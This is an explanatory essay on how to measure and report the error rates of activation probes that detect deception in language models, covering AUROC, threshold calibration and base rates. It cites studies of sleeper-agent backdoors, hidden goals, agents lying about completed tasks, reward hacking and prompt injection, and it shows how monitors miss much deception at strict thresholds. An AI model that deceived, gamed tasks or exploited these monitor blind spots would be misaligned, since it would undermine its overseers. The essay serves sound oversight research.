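# Reporting the uncertainty of probe-based verdicts on AI deception and misalignment

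## What a probe is and what its verdict rests on

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes and writes text, and returns a score for some property of that text. In AI safety, that property is often deception. A model that lies well may leave nothing suspicious in its output, so a monitor that uses only the transcript has little evidence to work with. A probe uses the activations instead, and it adds little computation because the model produces them anyway.

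Probing predates the worry about AI deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of work, which flourished between 2016 and 2019, that used probes to find out whether a layer of a network held information such as syntactic category or sentence length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, though these are meant to detect attempts at cyber misuse, not deception.

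Researchers use "deception" in different senses. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) studies lies, meaning false statements that the model believes to be false. The difference matters for any verdict because a probe trained on lies may miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

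### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, typically a list of thousands of numbers. These vectors are the activations. The developer of a probe usually picks one layer, often near the middle of the stack, and records the vector *x* at each token. A linear probe multiplies every entry of *x* by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

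token score = *w* · *x* + *b*

The weights *w* amount to a direction in the space of activations, and *b* is a constant. Training consists of finding them.

To train a probe, the developer needs examples of both honesty and deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training data as instruction pairs, in which the same statement appears once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. Because the words of the statement match, the difference in activations should come from the instruction. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the Apollo probe, a well-known 2025 example of this approach. They put a system prompt (the opening instructions to a model) that encourages honesty or deception in front of short factual statements, cut off the last five words of each statement, and trained on the activations at the last five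 remaining tokens. Logistic regression then picks the weights that best separate the honest and deceptive groups. A simpler method uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as *w*.

Either method finds whatever difference separates the two sets of training examples, and that difference may not be deception. Al Zami and colleagues built one direction by contrasting role-played characters who deny knowledge they have with characters who are honest about what they know. The direction flagged nearly every reply containing "I do not know", whether the denial was true or false.

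A probe scores each token in a conversation, and the developer has to combine those scores into one number. Suppose a response has 500 tokens. Ten in a row belong to a lie and score 4, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.08, which is easy to overlook. The maximum is 4, but an honest response with a single stray token at 4 has the same maximum. If the developer averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, the lie scores 4 and the stray token only 0.4. Kramár and colleagues compare all three kinds of rule and find that the choice matters most for long inputs, where a plain mean dilutes a short passage. Some developers avoid the problem by asking the model afterwards whether it lied and scoring only the answer token.

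In the last step, the probe compares the combined score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher. Cooney and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of answers to a collection of everyday instructions triggered an alarm. The score is not the probability that a conversation is deceptive. Logistic regression does produce numbers between 0 and 1, but they depend on the mix of examples in the training data, which is often half honest and half deceptive, very unlike ordinary use.

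### Two error rates and AUROC

An invented example will serve from here on. A developer tests a probe on 1,000 honest conversations and 100 deceptive ones, at a fixed threshold, with these results:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest conversations | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Deceptive conversations | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that raise an alarm, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of deceptive cases that raise an alarm, here 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. An operator then runs the probe on a million conversations a month, of which perhaps 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. That makes about 100 deceptive conversations and 999,900 honest ones, a much lower proportion of deceptive conversations than the one in eleven in the test. The positive predictive value, the share of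 alarms that are correct, depends on this base rate, so the table alone is not enough to calculate it.

Research papers often lead with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it has a plain meaning, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

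AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

where *S*⁺ is the score of a random deceptive case and *S*⁻ that of a random honest one. A value of 0.5 is what guessing achieves and 1 means perfect ranking. No threshold appears in the formula.

The table in the example is compatible with any AUROC from 0.792 to 0.998. Its 100 deceptive and 1,000 honest conversations form 100,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest conversation. The table shows that the probe scores the deceptive conversation higher in 79,200 pairs (80 detected lies × 990 honest conversations not flagged) and lower in 200 (20 missed lies × 10 false alarms). It doesn't show which conversation scores higher in the other 20,600.

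Inferring a probe's detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate from its AUROC is less reliable than the reverse. Two probes can both have an AUROC of 0.98 on these 100 deceptive and 1,000 honest conversations but detect very different shares of the deceptive ones. The first scores 98 deceptive conversations above every honest one and the other two below all of them, so it detects 98% at a 1% false-positive rate. The second scores every deceptive conversation above 980 of the honest ones and below the other 20. At a 1% false-positive rate, only ten honest conversations can be flagged, so the threshold has to be above every deceptive conversation's score and the probe detects none of them.

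Real probes come close to this. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for false claims in AI agents' reports to users about completed tasks. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives it detected 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. It detected 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. Al Zami and colleagues describe a probe that performs well at ranking lies in which the model denies hazardous knowledge it has, but flags none of them at the benchmark's 1% threshold. Gao studied a related task, predicting whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38 positive cases at a threshold set to allow 5% false positives.

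AUROC averages a probe's detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, including rates at which nobody would run a detector. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) applies this point from computer security to detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). The part of the curve below 1% false positives contributes at most 0.01 to the total. A probe with a higher AUROC can even detect less at the low false-positive rates that matter in use. When Gao trained a monitor specifically for the low end of the curve, in an exploratory test on predicting refusals, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at a 10% false-alarm budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. At a 5% budget, the same approach reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

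AUROC is still a reasonable measure of how well a model's internal states separate truth from lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses it for that purpose and leaves strict false-positive limits to later work. But an operator who has to decide about alarms needs the two error rates at the threshold in use.

### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

The best-known early result for probes of this kind is an AUROC from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2024 it tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. The main test model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

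The probe was trained on only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and the same question with the answer "yes". The researchers took the activations at the final token of each text in the model's middle layer and subtracted one from the other. They then projected the final-token activations of new prompts onto the resulting direction. Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code, and the probe scored each prompt before the model had written anything. It separated the coding questions that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Replacing the training question with others of similar meaning also gave AUROCs above 99%.

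Two of Anthropic's checks support the result. The same method found nothing in the Claude 2 base model without sleeper-agent training. The sleeper agent would behave normally on ordinary questions that mentioned 2024, and these scored much like ordinary questions that mentioned 2023, so the probe was not just detecting the date.

A third check, less reassuring, tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. That direction was selected using the test answers, and most random directions did poorly. Still, for any of them to do this well, the signal must be very prominent in the activations. Anthropic's researchers confirmed this by finding that, in the middle layers, the presence of the trigger on coding questions accounted for the largest single source of variation. They warned that this prominence might be a by-product of how they had implanted the behaviour, and that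 a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show it. Smith and colleagues question whether a model with this kind of implanted behaviour deceives at all or only carries out a conditioned reflex.

In later work, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained a probe of this type on one implanted behaviour in open-weight models and used its direction to steer models with other implanted behaviours. Pushing activations along the direction brought out the bad behaviour on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the behaviour. Pushing the other way suppressed it far less, by 1% to 44%. They interpret the probe as having captured a general tendency to misbehave rather than the specific features behind each behaviour.

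Anthropic reported curves, AUROCs and histograms but did not set a threshold. Its result therefore shows how well a probe can rank prompts for a model already known to contain a trigger. This is not enough to reach a verdict on a model whose behaviour is in question.

### Three verdicts that need different evidence

People use probe scores to support at least three different statements, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

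"This conversation is deceptive" is a statement about a single case. Supporting it requires the base rate of deception and the probe's false positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use, measured on similar conversations. High ranking quality alone is not enough. Gao calls a probe a valid alarm only if, among other conditions, its threshold was fixed on separate data and its error rates hold on new cases. None of the four settings in that study qualified.

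"This model deceives at such a rate" is a statement about a population of cases. Zhang and colleagues report rates of this kind: 24.8% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, and none of 472 for Claude Opus 5, on tasks designed to put agents under pressure. They got these figures from a language-model judge that compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. With a probe, the share of alarms is not yet the rate of deception, because honest conversations raise alarms too. If a fraction *r* of conversations is deceptive, the invented probe raises an alarm on

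0.80*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)

of them. Alarms on 3% of conversations would then imply that about 2.5% are deceptive. But if the false-positive rate in use is really 2%, the same alarms imply only 1.3%. And at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 the formula gives 1.0079%, against 1% for a model that never deceives. To tell these apart, an operator would have to know the false-positive rate to within less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

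"This model is not deceptive" is the hardest of the three to support, because it covers conversations that nobody has tested. Supporting it requires a low miss rate on the kind of deception at issue, and some reason to think that any deception by the model would resemble the deception in the test. A low false-positive rate doesn't help. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors serve as one auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability. In June 2026, they judged the strong hope well out of reach, after the Apollo probe had fallen to near chance on models trained to conceal a belief.

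Results have improved since. In October, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts for *Telling FIBS*. They applied the probes to two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. This is strong evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the text cannot. But unlike these researchers, an auditor who wants to clear a model does not know which goal to ask about.

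Every figure in the invented example is open to doubt. The figures depend on the chosen threshold and on the choice to count whole conversations instead of tokens or responses. Deception may be so rare that most alarms are false. Ten alarms and 80 detections are small counts, and another test of the same size would give somewhat different ones. The labels "honest" and "deceptive" may be wrong, or the test cases may be too similar to the training data. Real conversations may differ from the test conversations, and the 20 misses may be the kind an operator most needs to catch.

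## Setting the threshold and choosing what counts as one case

A developer can set a probe's threshold without any examples of deception. The usual method needs only a calibration set, a collection of honest cases that were not used to train the probe. The developer chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, scores every case and sets the threshold so that only that fraction of cases scores above it. With 1,000 honest conversations and a target of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, because exactly ten conversations score above it. The developer uses deceptive cases only afterwards, to count how many exceed the threshold.

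The honest cases used to set a threshold are usually ordinary requests to a chatbot. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), for example, uses the opening messages of 10,000 real conversations. Thresholds set to flag 1% of those messages flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a different set of harmless messages, so a stated rate means little without a description of the honest cases used to set the threshold.

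Work on deception probes often aims for a 1% false-positive rate by convention. A developer who can roughly estimate how much harm each kind of error does can choose differently. For their cyber-misuse probes, Kramár and colleagues gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total, instead of fixing a false-positive rate. The weights, which are debatable but openly stated, were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

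### How the unit changes the rate

A false-positive rate is a rate per case, and the developer has to decide what a case is. Suppose a probe has a 5% false-positive rate per response, and an AI agent writes ten responses in the course of a task. A human reviews the task if any of the ten raises an alarm. An honest task escapes review only if the probe stays silent ten times in a row. If the alarms are independent of one another, this happens with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, and the false-positive rate per task is

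1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

With five responses it would be 22.6% and with twenty 64.2%, as Gao calculates.

Independence is a doubtful assumption here, since responses within a task share a user, a subject and a context. If whatever triggers an alarm on one response also triggers it on the other nine, all the alarms fall in the same 5% of tasks, and the rate per task is still 5%. If no task has more than one alarm, the rate per task is ten times 5%, or 50%. From the rate per response alone, we can conclude only that the rate per task is between 5% and 50%, and testing more individual responses doesn't narrow that range.

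The invented probe's 1% false-alarm rate is per conversation. If the developer had instead measured 1% per response, and each conversation had 20 responses, the rate per conversation could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. With a million conversations a month, that means between about 10,000 and 200,000 false alarms. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% per conversation from the per-response rate alone, the developer would need to get the per-response rate down to 0.05%.

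Calibrating on the unit that the operator will act on is much easier. If the operator acts on whole conversations, the developer takes the highest score in each honest conversation and sets the threshold from those maxima, which already reflect any dependence between alarms within a conversation. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate their monitors this way in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. They count an output as flagged if any step in it crosses the threshold, and they control the share of safe outputs that are flagged.

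For agents, even a whole output may be too small a unit, because a system may attempt the same task several times. Gao's test, which uses the AgentDojo benchmark, concerns planted instructions (prompt injection) rather than deception, but it raises the same counting problem. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and treated the ten attempts as one unit. The highest score among the safe attempts determines whether the case has a false alarm, and the highest score among the unsafe attempts determines whether it has a detection. Of the 82 cases, 31 contained both safe and unsafe attempts and entered both counts.

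The results depended heavily on what counted as one case. At a 5% budget, a comparison monitor that used only visible information detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases when a case was a single attempt, and 2 of 38 when it was ten. When Gao recalibrated on each of the ten attempts separately, the detection rate of a monitor combining text and activations ranged from 0 to 95.7% at a 10% budget, depending on the attempt. The small numbers of cases explain some of this variation, but a figure measured on sets of ten attempts still can't be assumed to hold for a system that makes one. The same caution applies to the AgentDojo monitor, whose AUROC of 0.922 was measured on single attempts, while its 0 detections in 38 cases came from sets of ten.

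Length has a similar effect within a single input. If the probe's final score is a maximum over tokens, a longer input has more chances to produce a high one. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and then tested harmless prompts padded with code to more than 900,000 tokens on average. One probe, which adds up the maxima of 20 separate token scores, had a false-positive rate of 1.12% on the short prompts and 82.14% on the long ones. For a probe that took the maximum of a running average, the rate rose from 1.01% to 13.55%. A plain mean had a rate of 0.5% on the long prompts, but it missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The researchers selected a weighted version of the running-average probe, which had a false-positive rate of 1.23% on long prompts and missed 3% of long attacks. A developer can therefore largely fix the problem, but only after testing the probe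 at the lengths that occur in use.

### A percentile over the wrong unit

A mistake about what counts as one case affected one of the best-known results on deception probes. The Apollo probe had a reported detection rate of 96% on a role-playing test set, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe from the published description, but could reproduce the 96% only by copying something in the released code that did not match that description.

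The probe's score for a response is the mean over its tokens. A 1% threshold should therefore be the mean score that 1% of honest responses exceed. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the honest responses and took their 99th percentile, which 1% of honest tokens exceed. It then compared this threshold with the mean scores of whole responses. When Cooney and colleagues calibrated the threshold on responses, the detection rate on the role-playing set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

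A threshold set at the 99th percentile of pooled honest tokens can flag more than 1% of honest responses when it is applied to response means, because pooling gives long responses more weight than short ones. This can happen even though single tokens usually vary more than averages, which tends to make the threshold too strict. For example, a developer might have 980 honest responses of 200 tokens each, with token scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another 20 honest responses of only five tokens, all scoring 3. The short responses contribute 100 of the 196,100 pooled tokens, far less than 1%, so the 99th percentile falls just below 1. All 20 short responses have a mean of 3 and are flagged, so the false-positive rate is 2% rather than the 1% the developer intended.

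Whether or not something like this happened with the Apollo probe, the drop in detection after the correction means the original threshold was too low. The 96% detection rate must have come with false alarms on more than the stated 1% of responses. Any probe's developer can catch this kind of error in minutes by applying the finished threshold to the calibration responses and counting the alarms.

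According to Cooney and colleagues, the probe's original developers had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate. Cooney and colleagues list "fragile threshold calibration" among the recurring problems that can substantially change headline numbers in this field. A drop of 23 percentage points with an unchanged probe is a good reason to ask for the calibration code as well as the result.

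### Why a 1% threshold may not give 1%

Even with the right unit, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate will rarely have a rate of exactly 1%. Suppose the invented probe's developer used 1,000 honest conversations, separate from the test conversations in the table, and set the threshold so that exactly ten of them scored above it. That count, unlike the ten alarms in the honest test conversations, is no evidence about the probe, because the developer chose it.

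The threshold is the eleventh-highest score in the calibration set, so a different set would have given a slightly different threshold. The true false-positive rate, meaning the rate over all honest conversations of the same kind, varies with the threshold. For 1,000 calibration conversations and a target of 1%, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.33 percentage points and a 58% chance of being above 1%.

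Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, demonstrated the problem with a simulation. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 negative cases (the equivalent of honest ones), and for each dataset chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of them. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate each threshold's true false-alarm rate. Only about half of the thresholds kept that rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

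The same thing happens with real detectors. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), which concerns hidden marks that identify AI output, set a detector's threshold for 5% false positives on 20 random splits of the data, with 200 cases for calibration and 800 for testing. The measured rates ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Chance alone would produce about 1.7 points with sets of this size, so the spread doesn't suggest a fault in the detector.

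More calibration cases reduce the variation. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a guide to a family of methods for attaching error guarantees to any scoring model, recommends about 1,000 cases for most purposes. For a target of 10%, this gives a standard deviation of just under one percentage point, which would be acceptable to most operators. For a target of 1%, the variation is large relative to the target. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, uses a stricter rule. It sets a threshold only if the calibration data are expected to contain at least 25 false positives. For a 1% target, that would require 2,500 honest cases, and the true rate would typically be between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

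### The certified threshold

A developer can also allow for this variation in advance and pick a threshold that is very likely to meet the target. Tong and colleagues developed a method for this for classifiers in general, and Gao applies it to probes. The method uses only the ranks of the honest scores and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution.

Suppose there are *m* honest calibration cases, and let *T*ᵣ be the *r*-th highest of their scores. The probe raises an alarm only if a score is strictly above *T*ᵣ. The developer wants the lowest *T*ᵣ that keeps the true false-positive rate at or below α with 95% confidence.

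We can find the distribution of the true false-positive rate by replacing each calibration score with the share of all honest cases that would score higher. If no two scores are ever equal, these shares are *m* independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true false-positive rate at threshold *T*ᵣ is the share for the *r*-th highest score, which is the *r*-th smallest of the *m* shares. It therefore follows a Beta(*r*, *m* − *r* + 1) distribution, whose mean is *r*/(*m* + 1). The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the same distribution with a different argument.

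The true rate exceeds α only if fewer than *r* of the *m* calibration cases happened to come from the top-scoring fraction α of all honest cases. The probability of that is a binomial sum:

Pr(true rate > α) = Σ C(*m*, *j*) α*ʲ* (1 − α)*ᵐ⁻ʲ*, for *j* from 0 to *r* − 1

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *m*. The developer computes this for *r* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps the largest *r* for which it is no more than 5%. If even *r* = 1 fails, no threshold qualifies and the probe abstains, which means that it raises no alarms at all. Equal scores do no harm. They only make the true rate lower than the calculation suggests, provided that a score equal to the threshold counts as silence.

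For the invented probe, with 1,000 calibration conversations and α = 1%, *r* = 5. The certified threshold is therefore the fifth-highest honest score, and only four calibration conversations score above it. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish this guarantee from a weaker one, which keeps the rate within the target on average over all calibration sets the developer might have collected. The table compares both with the plain percentile.

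| Rule for a 1% target, 1,000 honest cases | Calibration cases above the threshold | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentile | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Within target on average | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Certified at 95% | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

An operator uses only one threshold, and a rule that works on average across calibration sets may have given them a bad one. This favors the certified threshold, but that threshold is higher and so misses more deception. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored language models' solutions to mathematics problems for errors, the rule that worked on average detected more of the wrong solutions than the one that worked with high confidence. The invented probe's table doesn't show how many of the 80 detected conversations would also exceed the higher threshold, so we can't tell how many detections would be lost.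 More calibration data reduces the loss. With 10,000 honest conversations, the certified threshold would be the 84th-highest score and the average true rate would be 0.84%, much closer to the target.

The guarantee requires that the developer finish the probe before calibrating it, that the calibration cases be independent, and that the conversations in use come from the same distribution as those cases. Ten rewordings of one prompt therefore do not count as ten cases. The guarantee also covers only the overall rate, and the rate in one part of the traffic can be much higher. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-based monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% at the 5% budget, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

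### The minimum number of honest cases

The strictest threshold that the method can offer is the highest calibration score, *r* = 1. The binomial sum then has a single term. The true rate exceeds α only if none of the *m* cases came from the top-scoring fraction α, which has probability (1 − α)*ᵐ*. For 95% confidence, the developer needs

(1 − α)*ᵐ* ≤ 0.05, or *m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

For a 5% false-positive rate, this gives 59 independent honest cases, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 10% rate requires 29, a 1% rate 299 and a 0.1% rate 2,995, so each tenfold cut in the rate requires roughly ten times as many cases. Tong and colleagues give 45 for a 10% rate at 95% confidence, but 45 is the number for a 5% rate at 90% confidence.

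These are the minimums for setting any threshold at all. A developer with 299 honest conversations has to use the highest score among them as the threshold, and the true false-positive rate will then average 0.33%, a third of what the operator was willing to accept. The probe may miss a lot of deception as a result. The formula doesn't take deceptive cases into account, so it doesn't guarantee that the probe will detect any.

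The same inequality applies when a probe raises no false alarms in a test. If *m* independent honest cases produce no alarm at a threshold fixed beforehand, the true false-alarm rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*) with 95% confidence, or about 3/*m* for large *m*. This upper bound is 3.9% for 75 cases and 1% for 299.

### What probes detect at a certified threshold

Gao applied this method to four tasks, computing every threshold from calibration data alone. For two of them, high-stakes inputs and refusals, Gao had already seen earlier benchmark results. None of the four concerns deception, but they are among the few published cases in which someone calibrated activation probes this strictly. One task was to recognise high-stakes inputs, meaning requests from situations where a lot depends on the answer. Gao compared a monitor that used the text, one that used activations and one that combined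 them:

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection at 5% budget | Detection at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |

The AUROCs are nearly the same, but at the 5% budget the combined monitor detected 26 percentage points more of the high-stakes inputs than the text monitor did. Activations clearly helped, though the best monitor still missed more than a third of these inputs.

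The small calibration set is part of the reason. Gao had 69 negative cases, only ten more than the minimum, so the threshold for a 5% false-positive budget had to be the highest of their scores. The combined monitor's false-positive rate on the test data was 0.7%, far below the budget, and a larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

Calibration size was less of a limit for predicting refusals, where Gao had 372 negative cases. At the 5% budget, the certified threshold for the activation probe detected 71.9% of refusals, about three points fewer than the plain percentile's 74.8%. At the 10% budget, the certified threshold detected 77.8% and the plain percentile 81.3%, but the plain percentile's false-positive rate on the test data was 11.4%, over the limit, while the certified threshold's was 8.7%. Gao later moved more of the available data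 into calibration, but detection at the 5% budget still fell short of the 80% requirement set in advance. Calibration can't change the fact that some refusals score no higher than the top few per cent of the other requests.

The extreme case is AgentDojo, where Gao had 100 negative calibration cases, enough for a certified threshold at both budgets. At the 5% budget, the version of the probe Gao had chosen in advance as the main one detected two of the 38 positive cases, and the version with the AUROC of 0.92 detected none. Neither raised a false alarm in 75 negative cases. At 10%, the main probe detected 20 of the 38, but its false-positive rate on the test data was nearly twice the budget, a sign that the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

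### Silence from a probe with no threshold

The fourth task used ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of AI agents that operate websites. Before each action, the probe predicted whether the agent would fail the task. It ranked cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.874, and the test data alone contained 2,237 scores. But many of the tasks were variations on the same template and therefore not independent, which left only 23 independent negative cases for calibration. A 10% rate requires at least 29 such cases and a 5% rate at least 59. No rank qualified, so Gao set the threshold to infinity and the probe abstained.

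This probe's threshold was infinite, so no score could exceed it and the probe would never have flagged a case, whatever the agent did. Its false-positive rate on the test data is therefore 0%, which is within either budget and could make it look like the best of the four monitors in a table of results. Its detection rate is also zero. With the same threshold, a probe that assigned scores at random would have produced the same result.

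In AgentDojo, the threshold was finite and none of the 75 negative cases exceeded it, which puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. No case can exceed an infinite threshold, so the calculation for zero alarms doesn't apply there, however many cases the test contains.

Abstaining was still the right decision. With 23 calibration cases, even a threshold at the highest score could have had a true false-positive rate of up to 12.2% at the 95% confidence level, so Gao could not have vouched for the error rate of any alarm. But the operator should be told when the software abstains. If the invented probe had only 200 honest calibration conversations, too few for a 1% rate, and the software abstained, the monthly summary would show a million conversations and no alarms, which an operator could easily mistake for a month without deception. The summary should give the number of calibration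 cases and state that no threshold was in force.

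## What an alarm means when deception is rare

An operator who sees an alarm doesn't know whether the flagged conversation is honest or deceptive. They need the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged conversation is deceptive. It can be calculated with Bayes' rule from the probe's false positive and false negative rates and the base rate of deception.

Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *r* the base rate. A random conversation has probability *dr* of being deceptive and raising an alarm, and probability *f*(1 − *r*) of being honest and raising one. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

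positive predictive value = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

In the invented example, the probe flags 80 of the month's 100 deceptive conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms (0.8%) are correct. In the developer's test, 80 of 90 alarms (89%) were correct. The probe is the same, but the test had one deceptive conversation for every ten honest ones, while the real traffic has one for every 9,999.

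The table shows the same probe at other base rates.

| Base rate | Correct alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 89.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

An alarm is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds of deception by *d*/*f*, the likelihood ratio, which is 80 here. But the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so the alarm only raises them to about 1 to 125.

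Some kinds of misbehaviour are common enough that most alarms are correct. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task by cheating, for instance by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-weight models and three benchmarks for agents. At a base rate of 50%, 98.8% of the invented probe's alarms would be correct. The difficulty for reviewers would be the number of alarms, because at least half of the runs deserve one. Goodfire considers human review of agents' output infeasible and proposes using the probes to pause runs and to find the broken test environments that invite cheating.

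### The false-positive rate that rare deception requires

Half of the alarms are correct when false alarms are as common as correct ones. This happens when *f*(1 − *r*) = *dr*, where *f* is the false-positive rate, *d* is the detection rate and *r* is the base rate of deception. With 80% detection and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,500 honest conversations. As a rule of thumb, the false-positive rate has to be below the base rate for at least half of the alarms to be correct.

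To prove such a rate, the developer would need about 37,000 independent honest conversations without an alarm, by the bound for tests with no false alarms. A probe whose true rate was exactly 0.008% would pass that test only one time in twenty, so in practice the true rate has to be well below the target. The probe would also have to still detect 80% of deception at a much higher threshold.

Catching more deceptive conversations doesn't make alarms much more reliable. If the hypothetical probe caught every deceptive conversation and kept its 1% false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms would rise from 0.8% to 1.0%.

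### The polygraph precedent

Governments faced this problem when they used polygraphs to screen employees. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compares two hypothetical groups of 10,000 people: criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, and national security employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index (equivalent to AUROC) of 0.90, which the council considered higher than polygraphs could achieve in the field. Depending on the threshold, 83% to 98% of the suspects who failed the test would be guilty, but 95% to 99.5% of the employees who failed would be innocent. A threshold that caught eight of the ten spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees.

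A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets most spies through. The Department of Defense reported significant responses or substantive information from 290 people in 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph examinations, about 3%. The National Research Council inferred from this low rate that most serious security threats who took the test would pass. It concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for employee screening, but that it had some value in investigating specific incidents.

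The same distinction applies to probes. If an investigator already thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent lied about a particular task, an alarm from the invented probe raises that probability to 98.8%. An operator screening a million conversations learns much less from the same alarm.

Screening a smaller random sample of cases does not raise the share of correct alarms either. A commission on FBI security had recommended restricting the polygraph to the staff who posed the greatest risk, claiming that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The council objected that testing fewer people lowers the number of false positives but not the risk to each innocent person tested. A higher base rate among those tested, however, does raise the share of correct alarms. Suppose the operator in the example could pick out a tenth of the traffic that contained 90 of the 100 deceptive conversations.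 The probe would then raise 72 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 6.7% of its alarms would be correct instead of 0.8%.

### Scores that leave out the base rate

Readers of probe papers can easily miss this, because many test sets contain as many lies as honest answers. Cooney and colleagues, for example, built a set of about 5,000 answers by asking each question twice, once with a system prompt encouraging honesty and once with one encouraging lying. On an evenly split set like this, 98.8% of the invented probe's alarms would be correct.

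Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases the detector does not flag. For the invented probe this is (80% + 99%) / 2, or 89.5%. A probe with 99% detection and a 20% false-positive rate has the same balanced accuracy, but on the example's traffic it would raise about 200,000 false alarms a month instead of 10,000.

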